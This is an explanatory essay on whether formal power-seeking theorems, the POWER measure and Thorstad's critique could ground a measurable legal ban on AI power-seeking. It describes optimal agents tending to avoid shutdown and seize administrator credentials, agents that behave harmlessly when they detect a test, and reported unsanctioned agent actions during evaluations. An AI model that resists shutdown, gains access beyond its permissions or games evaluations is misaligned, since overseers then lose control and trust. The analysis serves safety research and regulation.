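# Formal power-seeking theorems as a possible basis for a measurable AI prohibition

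## The proposed ban on power-seeking and what a compliance test would need

The proposed ban on power-seeking would forbid AI systems from gathering power for themselves, whether as money, computing capacity, access to other machines or influence over people. Its best-known wording dates from March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, one of which reads: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." A red line here prohibits an AI behaviour or capability regardless of the expected benefit. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation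 on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day.

The proposed ban on power-seeking uses the word "unduly" but gives no way to measure what counts as undue. Some of the other red lines name something a court could look for, such as whether humans explicitly approved an AI's self-replication or whether a cyberattack caused serious financial losses. The signatories asked for methods to make the red lines operational before any system came close to crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with empirical tests or with "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

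Existing theorems about power-seeking might supply the measure the proposed ban lacks, if someone can turn them into a compliance test. Such a test would be a fixed procedure that takes an AI agent and its setting and returns pass or fail, with the same result no matter who runs it.

### Red-line proposals and laws since 2024

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article written after the Beijing statement by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and other members of a Forum council on AI, sets out three properties of a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable (clarity), violations should be severe harms that plainly breach social norms (obvious unacceptability), and the line should hold across contexts, places and times (universality). The article cites the Beijing statement and offers nine examples of its own, but power-seeking is not among them. Two of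 the nine, self-replication and breaking into computer systems, are specific ways to gain power.

By the article's own account, some of its examples also fail its criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its effectiveness depends on what the user already knows and intends. Power-seeking would probably meet the criteria even less well, since renting a hundred servers is routine for an agent that runs a large web shop but alarming for one that answers email.

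In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign timed for the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on enforceable boundaries. That December one of its organisers brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London to discuss how to define and enforce them. The resulting report, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, records an idea that comes close to an operational rule on power, though not all participants backed it. The rule would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and to large financial or cloud-computing services, so that they could not acquire resources on their own. An inspector can check access permissions, but the rule covers only some of the ways a model could gain power. Participants noted that a capable model could persuade or instruct a person to obtain the resources for it.

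The measurable thresholds still did not exist in September 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined the thresholds in company frameworks, summit pledges and civil-society campaigns and found them "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". Its example is "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies and governments use about help with biological weapons. The phrase describes the right concern but does not define anything an enforcer could measure.

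Legislators do use numbers, but to measure things other than power. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 attaches duties to catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds measure harm, and an AI system could gain a good deal of power before anyone was harmed.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills to ban superintelligent AI outright are before legislators in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It is not law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to *Sanders superintelligence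 ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligent if it meets either of two criteria: it beats human cognitive performance in most domains, or it is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentioned overthrowing or undermining the US government as one form of disempowerment. The second criterion concerns power, but only in an extreme form and as a capability. A system that accumulated money and servers but could not disempower anyone would not meet that criterion.

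The bill also forbids any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, names two of them: the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. None of these five is itself the acquisition of power or resources, though hacking can help a system acquire them. The only firm number in the bill's definitions belongs to a separate pause on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations.

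The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, lists power-seeking behaviour among the things that may lead to a loss of human control. Developers who sign the code must assess that risk, but the code sets no unit for measuring power. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "state of the art" methods for risk modelling in general without defining them.

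The law is even less developed elsewhere. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions on uses outnumber prohibitions on capabilities by nearly four to one, so authorities tend to intervene only after harm has occurred. A rule on power-seeking would be one of the rarer prohibitions on capabilities, because it is meant to catch an AI system before the power is used.

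### Five requirements for a test

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute and two AI developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. To decide which of the nineteen broke the Beijing rule, a regulator would need a defined quantity, inputs it can obtain, consistent results across testers, a justified threshold, and a test that resists gaming.

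The ban needs a defined quantity to meet both the Forum's criterion of clarity and a standard the industry has already accepted. In May 2024 sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Without a definition, one assessor might count the dollars an agent obtained and another the accounts it took over, and they would rank the same nineteen events differently.

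A quantity is of little use in a compliance test if only the laboratory can compute it, or if nobody can. Osogami (2025) raises this objection to impact measures in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*. These measures score an action by how far it changes which situations remain reachable or which goals remain achievable, so they require someone to observe the state of the environment. That is easy in a grid world, a toy problem on a small board, but nobody can fully observe the environment of an agent with a browser and a bank account. Osogami instead proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take without a human, because developers can at least see the agent's actions. Similarly, training compute is popular with legislators because developers can calculate it from their own records.

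Different testers must also get the same result. The Sanders–Casar bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, its criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. If two competent laboratories can test the same agent and disagree, the outcome of a prosecution depends on which one the prosecutor hired. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* complained that developers have no standard template for reporting evaluations, which makes results from different organisations hard to compare. Results from a test built on a mathematical model could also vary with the tester's modelling choices, so every free choice has to be fixed in advance unless someone can show that it makes no difference.

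Someone then has to set a threshold and justify it. The experts in London ran into this problem with self-improvement. AI systems already help build their successors, and because the process is continuous, any limit on it looks arbitrary. Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Osogami calls the figures of 10^25 and 10^26 operations arbitrary and without scientific grounding, while granting that training compute has predicted the abilities of most existing language models fairly well. Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds, set with a margin of safety and against an explicit base case. That is a sensible standard for a regulator, but it still requires an argument connecting the number to a harm.

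The last requirement concerns two kinds of cheating. A developer may tune a system until it passes, as happens with public benchmarks. The system itself may also behave differently when it detects a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In Osogami's simple version, an agent acts harmlessly until a date by which its owners will have deployed it. Rules on power are also easy to evade by holding power through others. A test that counts what an agent owns would miss servers that the agent, or the company behind it, controls but leaves in someone else's name.

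Training compute meets some of these demands but not others. It is a defined quantity, the data needed to calculate it exist, and two auditors with the same records should roughly agree. But the threshold is poorly justified, and the size of a training run does not show whether an agent tried to increase its power.

### Agents, goals and optimal policies

The theorems belong to the mathematics of decision-making, in which an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A visitor travelling around a city by tram is an agent. A state is the part of the situation that matters to the decision, which here is the stop where the visitor is standing. The available actions are to board one of the trams or to stay put. Trams sometimes get diverted, so an action leads to the next state only with some probability. For example, line 4 from the central station might reach the museum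 nine times in ten and the depot otherwise. The states, actions and probabilities together form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the visitor got there.

A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. For example, someone who loves paintings would assign a high number to the museum, while a swimmer would assign one to the beach. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, such as "take line 4 if you are at the central station, and stay if you are at the museum". An optimal policy achieves the highest attainable total reward for a given reward function.

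That total depends on how much the future counts. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more. If the visitor passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Suppose the museum is one ride away and worth 6 for every step spent there, while the beach is three rides away and worth 10 per step. All other stops are worth nothing, and the trams run as marked. With γ = 0.9, going to the museum and staying yields 54, while going to the beach and staying yields 72.9. With γ = 0.5, the museum yields 6 and the beach 2.5. The optimal policy changes even though the visitor's tastes are the same, so a tester's choice of γ partly determines what the ideal agent does.

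### Why power helps with most goals

Whichever stop the visitor turns out to prefer, it helps to hold a valid ticket, and it usually helps to start from the central station rather than the end of a branch line. Steve Omohundro made the corresponding argument about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. He argued that goal-directed AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both are useful for nearly everything else. Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means serve so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Both arguments are informal and leave open what counts as power, how many goals "most" is, and which agents the claim covers. A theorem looks attractive to a rule-maker because its terms, including power, must be defined, and anyone who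 accepts its premises must accept the result. The Beijing signatories listed mathematical proof among the evidence that developers might offer, and the World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard for establishing the properties of software. A result that holds across many goals might also spare the regulator from finding out a particular system's goals, and the experts in London regarded the true goals of powerful AI systems as a basic gap in scientific understanding. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind in work published in 2021, defining power roughly as the average value an agent could attain over many possible goals.

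## How the theorems define power and how to compute it

The mathematical definition starts from the everyday sense of power as the ability to get things done, whatever those things turn out to be. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the main theorems, told the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, expresses this idea as a number. The number depends on the state an agent is in, regardless of what the agent goes on to do there. An agent that holds administrator credentials and never uses them has as much power as one that uses them every day. This suits a rule meant to apply before an AI system does any harm, but the number does not measure the agent's intentions.

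### Average optimal value

The optimal value of a state is the highest total reward an agent can attain from that state under a given reward function. In the tram example with γ = 0.9, the optimal value of the central station is 54 for a visitor who cares only about the museum and 72.9 for one who cares only about the beach.

If a tester does not know which of the two will turn up and considers them equally likely, the average optimal value of the central station is 63.45. In general, the tester averages over a reward distribution, which gives each possible reward function a probability:

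V_avg(s, γ) = E[V*(s, R, γ)]

Here V*(s, R, γ) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The average is taken after each visitor has chosen the best route for their own goal. Choosing one route in advance for both visitors would give a lower average. For example, sending both to the beach yields 36.45.

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives a practical reason to care about this average. The agent in its example can get from any state to any other. It occasionally receives a task, with known odds for each task, and has as much free time as it needs between tasks. It does best to spend that time moving to the state with the highest average optimal value, much as a taxi driver waits where the next fare is likely to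 be close.

### The POWER formula

Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the current state, which the agent collects no matter what it does next, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues remove both defects and write the result in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, R, γ) − R(s)]

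The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent has no control over already being there. If the reward distribution treats all states alike, this subtracts the same amount from every state on average and leaves their ranking unchanged. With other distributions it can change the ranking. Without the subtraction, a state that most goals reward would look powerful even if the agent had to leave it at once and had no say in where it went.

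After the current reward is subtracted, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the reward per step, counted from the next step onwards. It therefore always lies between the lowest and highest reward a state can have.

At γ = 0.9 the factor is 1/9, and the current stop is worth nothing to either visitor, so the optimal values of 54 and 72.9 become 6 and 8.1. The POWER of the central station is their average, 7.05. The museum's 6 equals its reward per step. The beach's 8.1 is below its reward of 10 per step because its visitor travels two steps longer than the museum's visitor.

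The formula does not work at γ = 0, where it divides by zero, or at γ = 1, where the total can be infinite. Turner and colleagues use limits at both values and prove that they exist. With γ close to 0, POWER reflects only the choice of the next state. With γ close to 1, it depends on where the agent can eventually settle and hardly at all on the route.

POWER captures differences in control that a simpler count of reachable states misses. Suppose a conveyor belt carries one agent through five states in a fixed order, while another agent can settle in whichever of the five it likes. Both can reach five states, but only the second has a choice. If each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the first agent has a POWER of 1/2 and the second a POWER of 5/6.

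Turner and colleagues also object to empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how far an agent's actions influence its future states, because someone must arbitrarily choose how many steps ahead to look. This objection matters less to a regulator, who will rarely know an agent's discount rate, γ, and so must choose it almost as arbitrarily.

### The computation step by step

For a small model, a tester can estimate POWER as follows.

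1. List every state and every action, with the probability that each action leads to each next state.
2. Fix the discount rate and the reward distribution. The usual choice in this literature gives every state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, although other distributions can give different answers.
3. Draw one reward function at random, which means one number for each state.
4. Solve the MDP for that reward function, to find the optimal value of every state.
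5. For each state, subtract its own reward from its optimal value and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and average the results for each state. These averages are the estimates of POWER.
7. For each action under examination, take the POWER of the states it may lead to, weight each by its probability, and add them up. The action with the higher sum seeks more POWER.

Step 7 is Turner and colleagues' definition of a POWER-seeking action. It compares two actions available in the same state, so no action is POWER-seeking on its own.

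Most of the computing time goes into step 4. A standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess of zero for every state. In each sweep, it replaces every state's guess with the state's reward plus γ times the highest expected guess for the next state that any action offers. It repeats these sweeps until the numbers settle. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, about 690 sweeps bring the error in POWER below 0.001. The method computes the optimal values of all states together, so the same random draws can be used for every state in the model.

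### Shutdown, an ordinary account or administrator credentials

For example, an agent running on a company's computers might have three options. It can accept shutdown, which leads to a single final state. It can keep its ordinary account, which lets it run on either of two machines. Or it can take administrator credentials, which let it run on any of five. A state includes both the machine and the agent's access, so running on the first machine with the credentials is a different state from running there without them. Once it has chosen, the agent can move between any two machines available under that option in one step and stay on any of them as long as it likes, but it cannot switch to another option.

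Each state gets an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One draw might assign 0.62 to shutdown, 0.35 and 0.48 to the two states of the ordinary account, and 0.91, 0.12, 0.57, 0.30 and 0.44 to the five states with credentials. An optimal agent goes to the best state in its group and stays there, so after steps 4 and 5 the three options score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.91. In another draw, shutdown might have the highest reward, and an agent with that goal would do best to accept shutdown.

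Averaged over all draws, the score of an option with n end states is the expected maximum of n random numbers. The probability that all n numbers fall below a given x is xⁿ, so the largest is n/(n + 1) on average.

| Option | End states | POWER | Standard error with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 1 | 1/2 (0.500) | 0.0029 |
| Keep the ordinary account | 2 | 2/3 (0.667) | 0.0024 |
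| Take administrator credentials | 5 | 5/6 (0.833) | 0.0014 |

These values hold for every γ between 0 and 1, because the agent can reach its favourite state in the group at the next step. The first increase in the table comes from adding one end state and the second from adding three, but both are exactly 1/6 because each further option adds less than the one before.

An agent that has been switched off scores 1/2, because the shutdown state receives a random reward like any other state and that reward averages 1/2. Turner and colleagues prove that with rewards of this kind the average reward is the lowest POWER a state can have, and that a state has it exactly when the agent has no choice about what follows. A score of 1/2, rather than 0, therefore means "no power". This affects comparisons: the credentials give the agent 25 percent more POWER than the ordinary account on the raw numbers,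 but twice as much when measured from 1/2. Rewards between 0 and 10 would also multiply every figure by ten. Because percentages depend on where the scale starts, a compliance test would have to use differences instead, and it would have to fix the range of rewards.

### Sampling error

The example can be solved by hand, but in most models a tester has to rely on random draws. The standard errors in the table show how far an estimate from 10,000 draws typically falls from the true value. They are far smaller than the 0.167 gap between one option and the next.

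If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does each draw's result after step 5. In any model, the standard error of an estimate from 10,000 draws is then at most 0.005, and the estimate for a given state falls within 0.014 of the true value at least 95 percent of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Sampling error affects a pass-or-fail verdict only when the true value is very close to the threshold. Two laboratories that test the credentials option with their own random draws will typically get results about 0.002 apart. If the threshold were 0.833, one laboratory might pass the agent and the other fail it. The regulator can prevent this by prescribing the program and the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, so that both laboratories use identical reward functions. Their shared estimate may still be slightly wrong, so a careful regulator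 would also treat results within the error margin as undecided and ask for more draws.

### What the comparison of actions leaves open

The Beijing statement refers to actions that "increase" an AI system's power, which suggests comparing the agent's power before and after an action. By that test, the agent in the credentials example loses power when it takes the credentials. Before choosing, it can still reach all eight end states, and with γ close to 1 its POWER is close to 8/9. Taking the credentials rules out three of those states and lowers its POWER to 5/6. Turner and colleagues' definition avoids this odd result by comparing the credentials with another option. Taking the credentials gives the agent 1/6 more POWER than keeping the ordinary account.

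Actions that can fail cause a different difficulty. Suppose that the company monitors its systems and shuts the agent down whenever an attempt to take the credentials fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected POWER is

p × 5/6 + (1 − p) × 1/2

The attempt's score exceeds the ordinary account's 2/3 only if p, its chance of success, is greater than 1/2. An attempt with a 60 percent chance scores 0.70 and so seeks more POWER than keeping the account, while one with a 40 percent chance scores 0.63 and does not. A regulator is unlikely to want to excuse an agent because its attempt would probably fail. The test could instead score an attempt by the state that success would lead to, which is just as easy to compute but departs from the published definition.

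Delay also lowers POWER, by an amount that depends on γ. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent must first pass through a number of steps without any choice, its POWER is a mixture of the average reward and the POWER of the state where the wait ends. For an agent that has to wait k steps before it can use the credentials, this comes to

(1 − γᵏ) × 1/2 + γᵏ × 5/6

The credentials rank below the ordinary account after a wait of seven steps if γ = 0.9, or 69 steps if γ = 0.99. An agent that plants a hidden account for use much later would therefore pass or fail depending on the regulator's choice of γ. A high γ seems safer for a rule about power.

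A high γ also has a drawback, because it makes POWER nearly insensitive to reversible gains. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bound is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If the agent in the example could pick up the credentials and hand them back at will, holding them would hardly change its POWER, since without them it could get them one step later. By this measure, the agent's power comes from its access to the place where the company keeps the credentials.

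### Software that computes POWER

Turner and colleagues published code that computes POWER for small MDPs in which an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, with rewards drawn independently from a uniform distribution. In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the firm Gladstone AI, computed POWER in several grid worlds with help from Simon Suo. The largest single-agent grid had 220 cells. In a maze of 31 cells, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at the junctions and the least at the dead ends. A far-sighted agent had the most near the centre, where no part of the maze was very far away.

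Harris then put two agents into the maze, one standing for a human and one for a powerful AI. Each state recorded both positions, so there were 31 × 31 = 961 states. The program first found the human's optimal policy for each sampled goal, as if the AI did not exist, and held that policy fixed. It then found the AI's optimal policy against each fixed human policy and averaged the results over pairs of goals. Although the two agents' goals were statistically unrelated, the human's POWER was lowest when the AI stood at a junction and could move in many directions.

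In a second version, the two agents could not occupy the same cell, which left 930 states. With short-sighted agents, this change reversed the order of two positions that Harris had compared. The position that had given the human more POWER now gave less, because the AI stood next to the human and blocked the way. With far-sighted agents, the AI had its highest POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The Beijing rule covers influence as well as power, and here the calculation detected an advantage that consisted entirely of restricting someone else. Harris noticed that the advantage appeared rather abruptly as γ rose, so a tester who had chosen a lower γ would have missed it.

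Harris calls these findings anecdotal examples, a small selection from hundreds of experiments. They provide little evidence about how AI systems will treat people, but they show that a program can compute POWER for every state of a model with nearly a thousand states, including a model with a second party. For a single agent with 961 states, five actions in each state and no randomness, 10,000 draws at γ = 0.99 take about 33 billion elementary updates, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

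In October 2022, Gladstone AI released the software as an open-source Python package called POWERplay. It includes sample results and a function that regenerates any figure from Harris's series. The firm expected that a graduate student with some Python experience could start reproducing the experiments within an hour.

A regulator could use such a package almost unchanged if someone supplied the model. If two laboratories run it on the same file of states and transitions, with the same γ, reward distribution and seed, they should get the same POWER for every state. A laboratory that writes its own program should get results within sampling error of theirs. At this scale, POWER meets two of the five requirements for a compliance test, because it is a defined quantity and different testers get consistent results. Both depend on the file, however, and the file for Harris's largest two-agent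 maze describes 961 situations, far fewer than an agent with a browser and a bank account could encounter.

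## What the theorems prove, and why a tendency is not a violation

The POWER figures in the credentials example depend on which goals the tester averages over. With independent, uniform rewards, the credentials have a POWER of 5/6 and shutdown has 1/2. If the tester instead assumes that the agent wants only to be shut down, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the credentials have 0. So no theorem can establish that the credentials give more POWER whatever the goal, or that every optimal agent would take them. Turner and colleagues prove that both statements hold for "most" goals, which they define by shuffling rewards among states.

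### Permutations, orbits and "most"

A permutation of a reward function reassigns the same reward values among the states. The function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it.

The credentials example has nine states, including the starting state. An agent that wants only to be shut down has a reward function with a 1 on shutdown and a 0 everywhere else. The orbit of this function has nine members, each with the 1 on a different state. Five of them put it on a machine with credentials, so an optimal agent with one of those goals takes the credentials. Two put it on a machine with the ordinary account, and one puts it on shutdown. The last puts it on the starting state, which the agent cannot return to, so all three options are equally good. Taking the credentials is therefore better than using the ordinary account for five of the nine goals, worse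 for two, and equally good for the other two.

Turner and colleagues' definition generalises this count. A quantity f₁ is at least as large as f₂ for most goals if, in every orbit,

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂)

The two quantities might be the POWER of two states, or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote that f₁ must win or draw. Goals for which the two quantities are equal count for neither side. The definition can therefore hold even if nearly every goal in an orbit is of this kind, which makes it much weaker than "most" in ordinary English.

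Reward distributions also have orbits, since a permutation can change which state gets which probabilities of reward. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The claim about most distributions in the orbit then becomes an inequality about that one distribution, which is how the theorems connect with the POWER figures for the credentials.

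### Three results and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 of the paper compares two actions available in the same state, one of which leads to a richer set of options. It requires a symmetry in the environment. Swapping the labels within certain pairs of states must turn everything the agent could do after the poorer action into something it could do after the richer one, with the same timing and probabilities. Turner and colleagues say that the richer set of options then "contains a copy" of the poorer set.

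Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition. For most goals, the richer action leads to at least as much POWER as the poorer one if the agent cannot return to its present state after the poorer action. For most goals, the richer action is also at least as likely to be optimal as the poorer one if the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking one of them now. Both conclusions hold for every discount rate.

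The credentials example meets all these conditions. The two machines with the ordinary account pair, in order, with the first two machines with credentials. The agent cannot return to the starting state or switch options later. Each of the other three machines with credentials is the uniquely best place to be for some goal, so the two options cannot always tie, and the credentials are strictly favored in at least some orbits.

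Small changes break the symmetry. If the agent had to spend one step in a queue before it could use the credentials, the timing would no longer match and the proposition would not apply. A risk that the attempt ends in shutdown would also break the symmetry, because the ordinary account carries no such risk. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these symmetry conditions are hard to satisfy.

Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply because it leaves out timing. It covers agents that maximise their average reward per step, the case γ = 1, and depends only on how often an agent visits each state in the long run. If one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns worth choosing, then at least as many goals make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. Because the theorem is about where the agent ends up, it generally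 does not settle which action the agent takes first, except at a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of destinations.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, for most goals it is at least as likely to be optimal to end up somewhere else. If there are at least two others, the reverse claim fails. The often-repeated statement that optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off comes from this result. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, moving left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to move left, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

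The corollary applies equally to every other state in which the agent can stay. In the credentials example, an optimal agent also tends not to end up on the fourth machine with credentials. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. It tends not to stay on that spot, though it may well cross it. Shutdown differs only because it has no exit, so to end up elsewhere an agent must never enter it. The result also depends on representing shutdown as a single state. Thorstad's Dreamland case replaces that state with a large network of harmless states, which reverses the result.

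### Why swapping rewards proves the result

The proof matches every goal that favours the poorer option with one that favours the richer option. Suppose the best machine with the ordinary account is worth 0.9 and the best machine with credentials is worth 0.6, so a far-sighted agent keeps the ordinary account. Swapping the rewards within each pair of machines gives a new goal, under which one of the machines with credentials is worth 0.9 and neither of those with the ordinary account is worth more than 0.6. With this goal, the agent takes the credentials.

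In general, write V(A; R) for the best the agent can do with the ordinary account under the goal R, V(B; R) for the best it can do with the credentials, and φR for the goal after the swap. If R favours the ordinary account, then

V(A; φR) ≤ V(B; R) < V(A; R) ≤ V(B; φR)

The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours the ordinary account. The outer two hold because the credentials offer a copy of everything the account offers. Together, the three imply that φR favours the credentials.

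Swapping twice restores the original goal, so no two goals can have the same partner. The goals that favour the account therefore cannot outnumber those that favour the credentials. Some goals that favour the credentials have no partner on the other side, such as a goal whose highest-ranked state is the fifth machine with credentials. The proof counts goals but does not weight them by how likely they are.

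### How often each option is optimal

The optimality probability of an action is the chance that the action is optimal for a goal drawn from the reward distribution. With γ near 1 and independent, identically distributed rewards, an agent in the credentials example heads for whichever of the eight end states has the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/8, the ordinary account with probability 2/8, and the credentials with probability 5/8.

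Counting permutations gives the same fractions. Any goal with nine different rewards has 362,880 permutations. If γ is close enough to 1, taking the credentials is optimal for 226,800 of them, keeping the ordinary account for 90,720, and accepting shutdown for 45,360. But if the agent cares only about the next step, and each option first puts it in one particular state, then each option is optimal with probability 1/3. Proposition 6.9 permits this tie.

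The fraction 5/8 comes from a direct calculation. The theorems guarantee only that the count in favor of the credentials is at least as high as the count against them. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million such symmetries must produce a stronger tendency than an environment with one.

A regulator also cannot combine the pairwise results into a ranking. For a random goal and γ near 1, the credentials beat the ordinary account with probability 5/7, and the account beats shutdown with probability 2/3. But the full order, with the credentials first and shutdown last, holds for only 5/12 of goals, less than half. Turner and colleagues warn of this possibility in a footnote.

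### High POWER, common choices and power-seeking

Someone drafting a rule based on this mathematics could confuse three claims: that a state has high POWER, that most goals would lead an optimal agent to that state, and that a particular agent sought power. Only the third describes something like a violation of the Beijing rule.

In the credentials example, the state with the most POWER is also where most goals lead. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. Their agent can go north or north-east. Going north leaves three places where it could settle, so with uniform rewards and γ = 1 its POWER is 3/4. Going north-east leaves two of the same three, for a POWER of 2/3. Going north is therefore more POWER-seeking, yet it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for north-east. This is because, for two-thirds of goals, the best place to settle is one of the two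 that north-east also leads to, and going north is a detour.

The two measures disagree because POWER is a mean and optimality probability behaves like a median. One-third of goals need the northern route and gain 0.25 per step from it on average, while the other two-thirds lose almost nothing by detouring north when γ is close to 1. POWER averages these gains and losses, so it favours north, even though north-east is optimal for more goals and therefore has the higher optimality probability.

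The same split appears in the credentials example if the company shuts the agent down after a failed attempt. With a 55 percent chance of success, the attempt has an expected POWER of 0.683, slightly above the ordinary account's 0.667. But when γ is near 1, the attempt is better than keeping the account for only 49 percent of uniformly drawn goals. A regulator who flags the attempt for its higher POWER therefore cannot justify this by saying that most goals would lead an agent to make it.

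Whether an agent sought power is a question about that agent. An agent whose only goal was to be shut down would accept shutdown, and the theorems would still hold. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when the goal is known, but they then describe the permutations of that goal. A tester who knows the goal can solve the MDP to see what the agent would do.

The Beijing rule forbids actions taken "to unduly increase" an AI system's power, and this phrase could refer to an action's purpose or its effect. If effect is enough, the tester needs the definition of a POWER-seeking action and a limit on the increase, and the theorems about tendencies add nothing. If purpose matters, the tester needs evidence about the agent, such as its instructions or how it behaves when the credentials wouldn't help with its task. Taking the credentials is weak evidence that the agent wants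 power, because they are useful for so many goals, and the agent may only want to repair the fourth machine.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) develops the gap between tendencies and agents into a general criticism of the theorems. He distinguishes two ways of reading a claim about most permutations. It might describe how a fixed agent will behave, but such an agent maximises its own expected reward, which already includes any uncertainty about its goal, so further permutations make no difference to its choice. Or it might mean that the agent could easily have ended up with a permuted goal. That would depend on how designers and training shape goals, and the theorems don't model either.

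*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a revised version of the argument, calls this problem "motivational inertness" and illustrates it with an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. The agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each and everything else at 0, so it chooses shutdown. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of one of these states in either room would make the agent enter that room instead. Most permutations of the values lead away from shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it actually has.

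In Thorstad's moral example, a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the permutations of these values would make a crime the best choice. But the person does not have a three-quarters chance of committing a crime, because their values were formed by upbringing and moral understanding rather than at random.

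This objection shows that the theorems cannot be evidence that a particular agent broke a rule. It is weaker as an argument about how agents in general will behave, because it assumes that training gives them roughly the intended goals. Thorstad supports that assumption partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will act when it has tools and a task to finish. The nineteen unsanctioned actions counted by the UK's AI Security Institute show that training does not reliably keep agents within the limits their developers intended, though they do not show that the agents had power as a goal.

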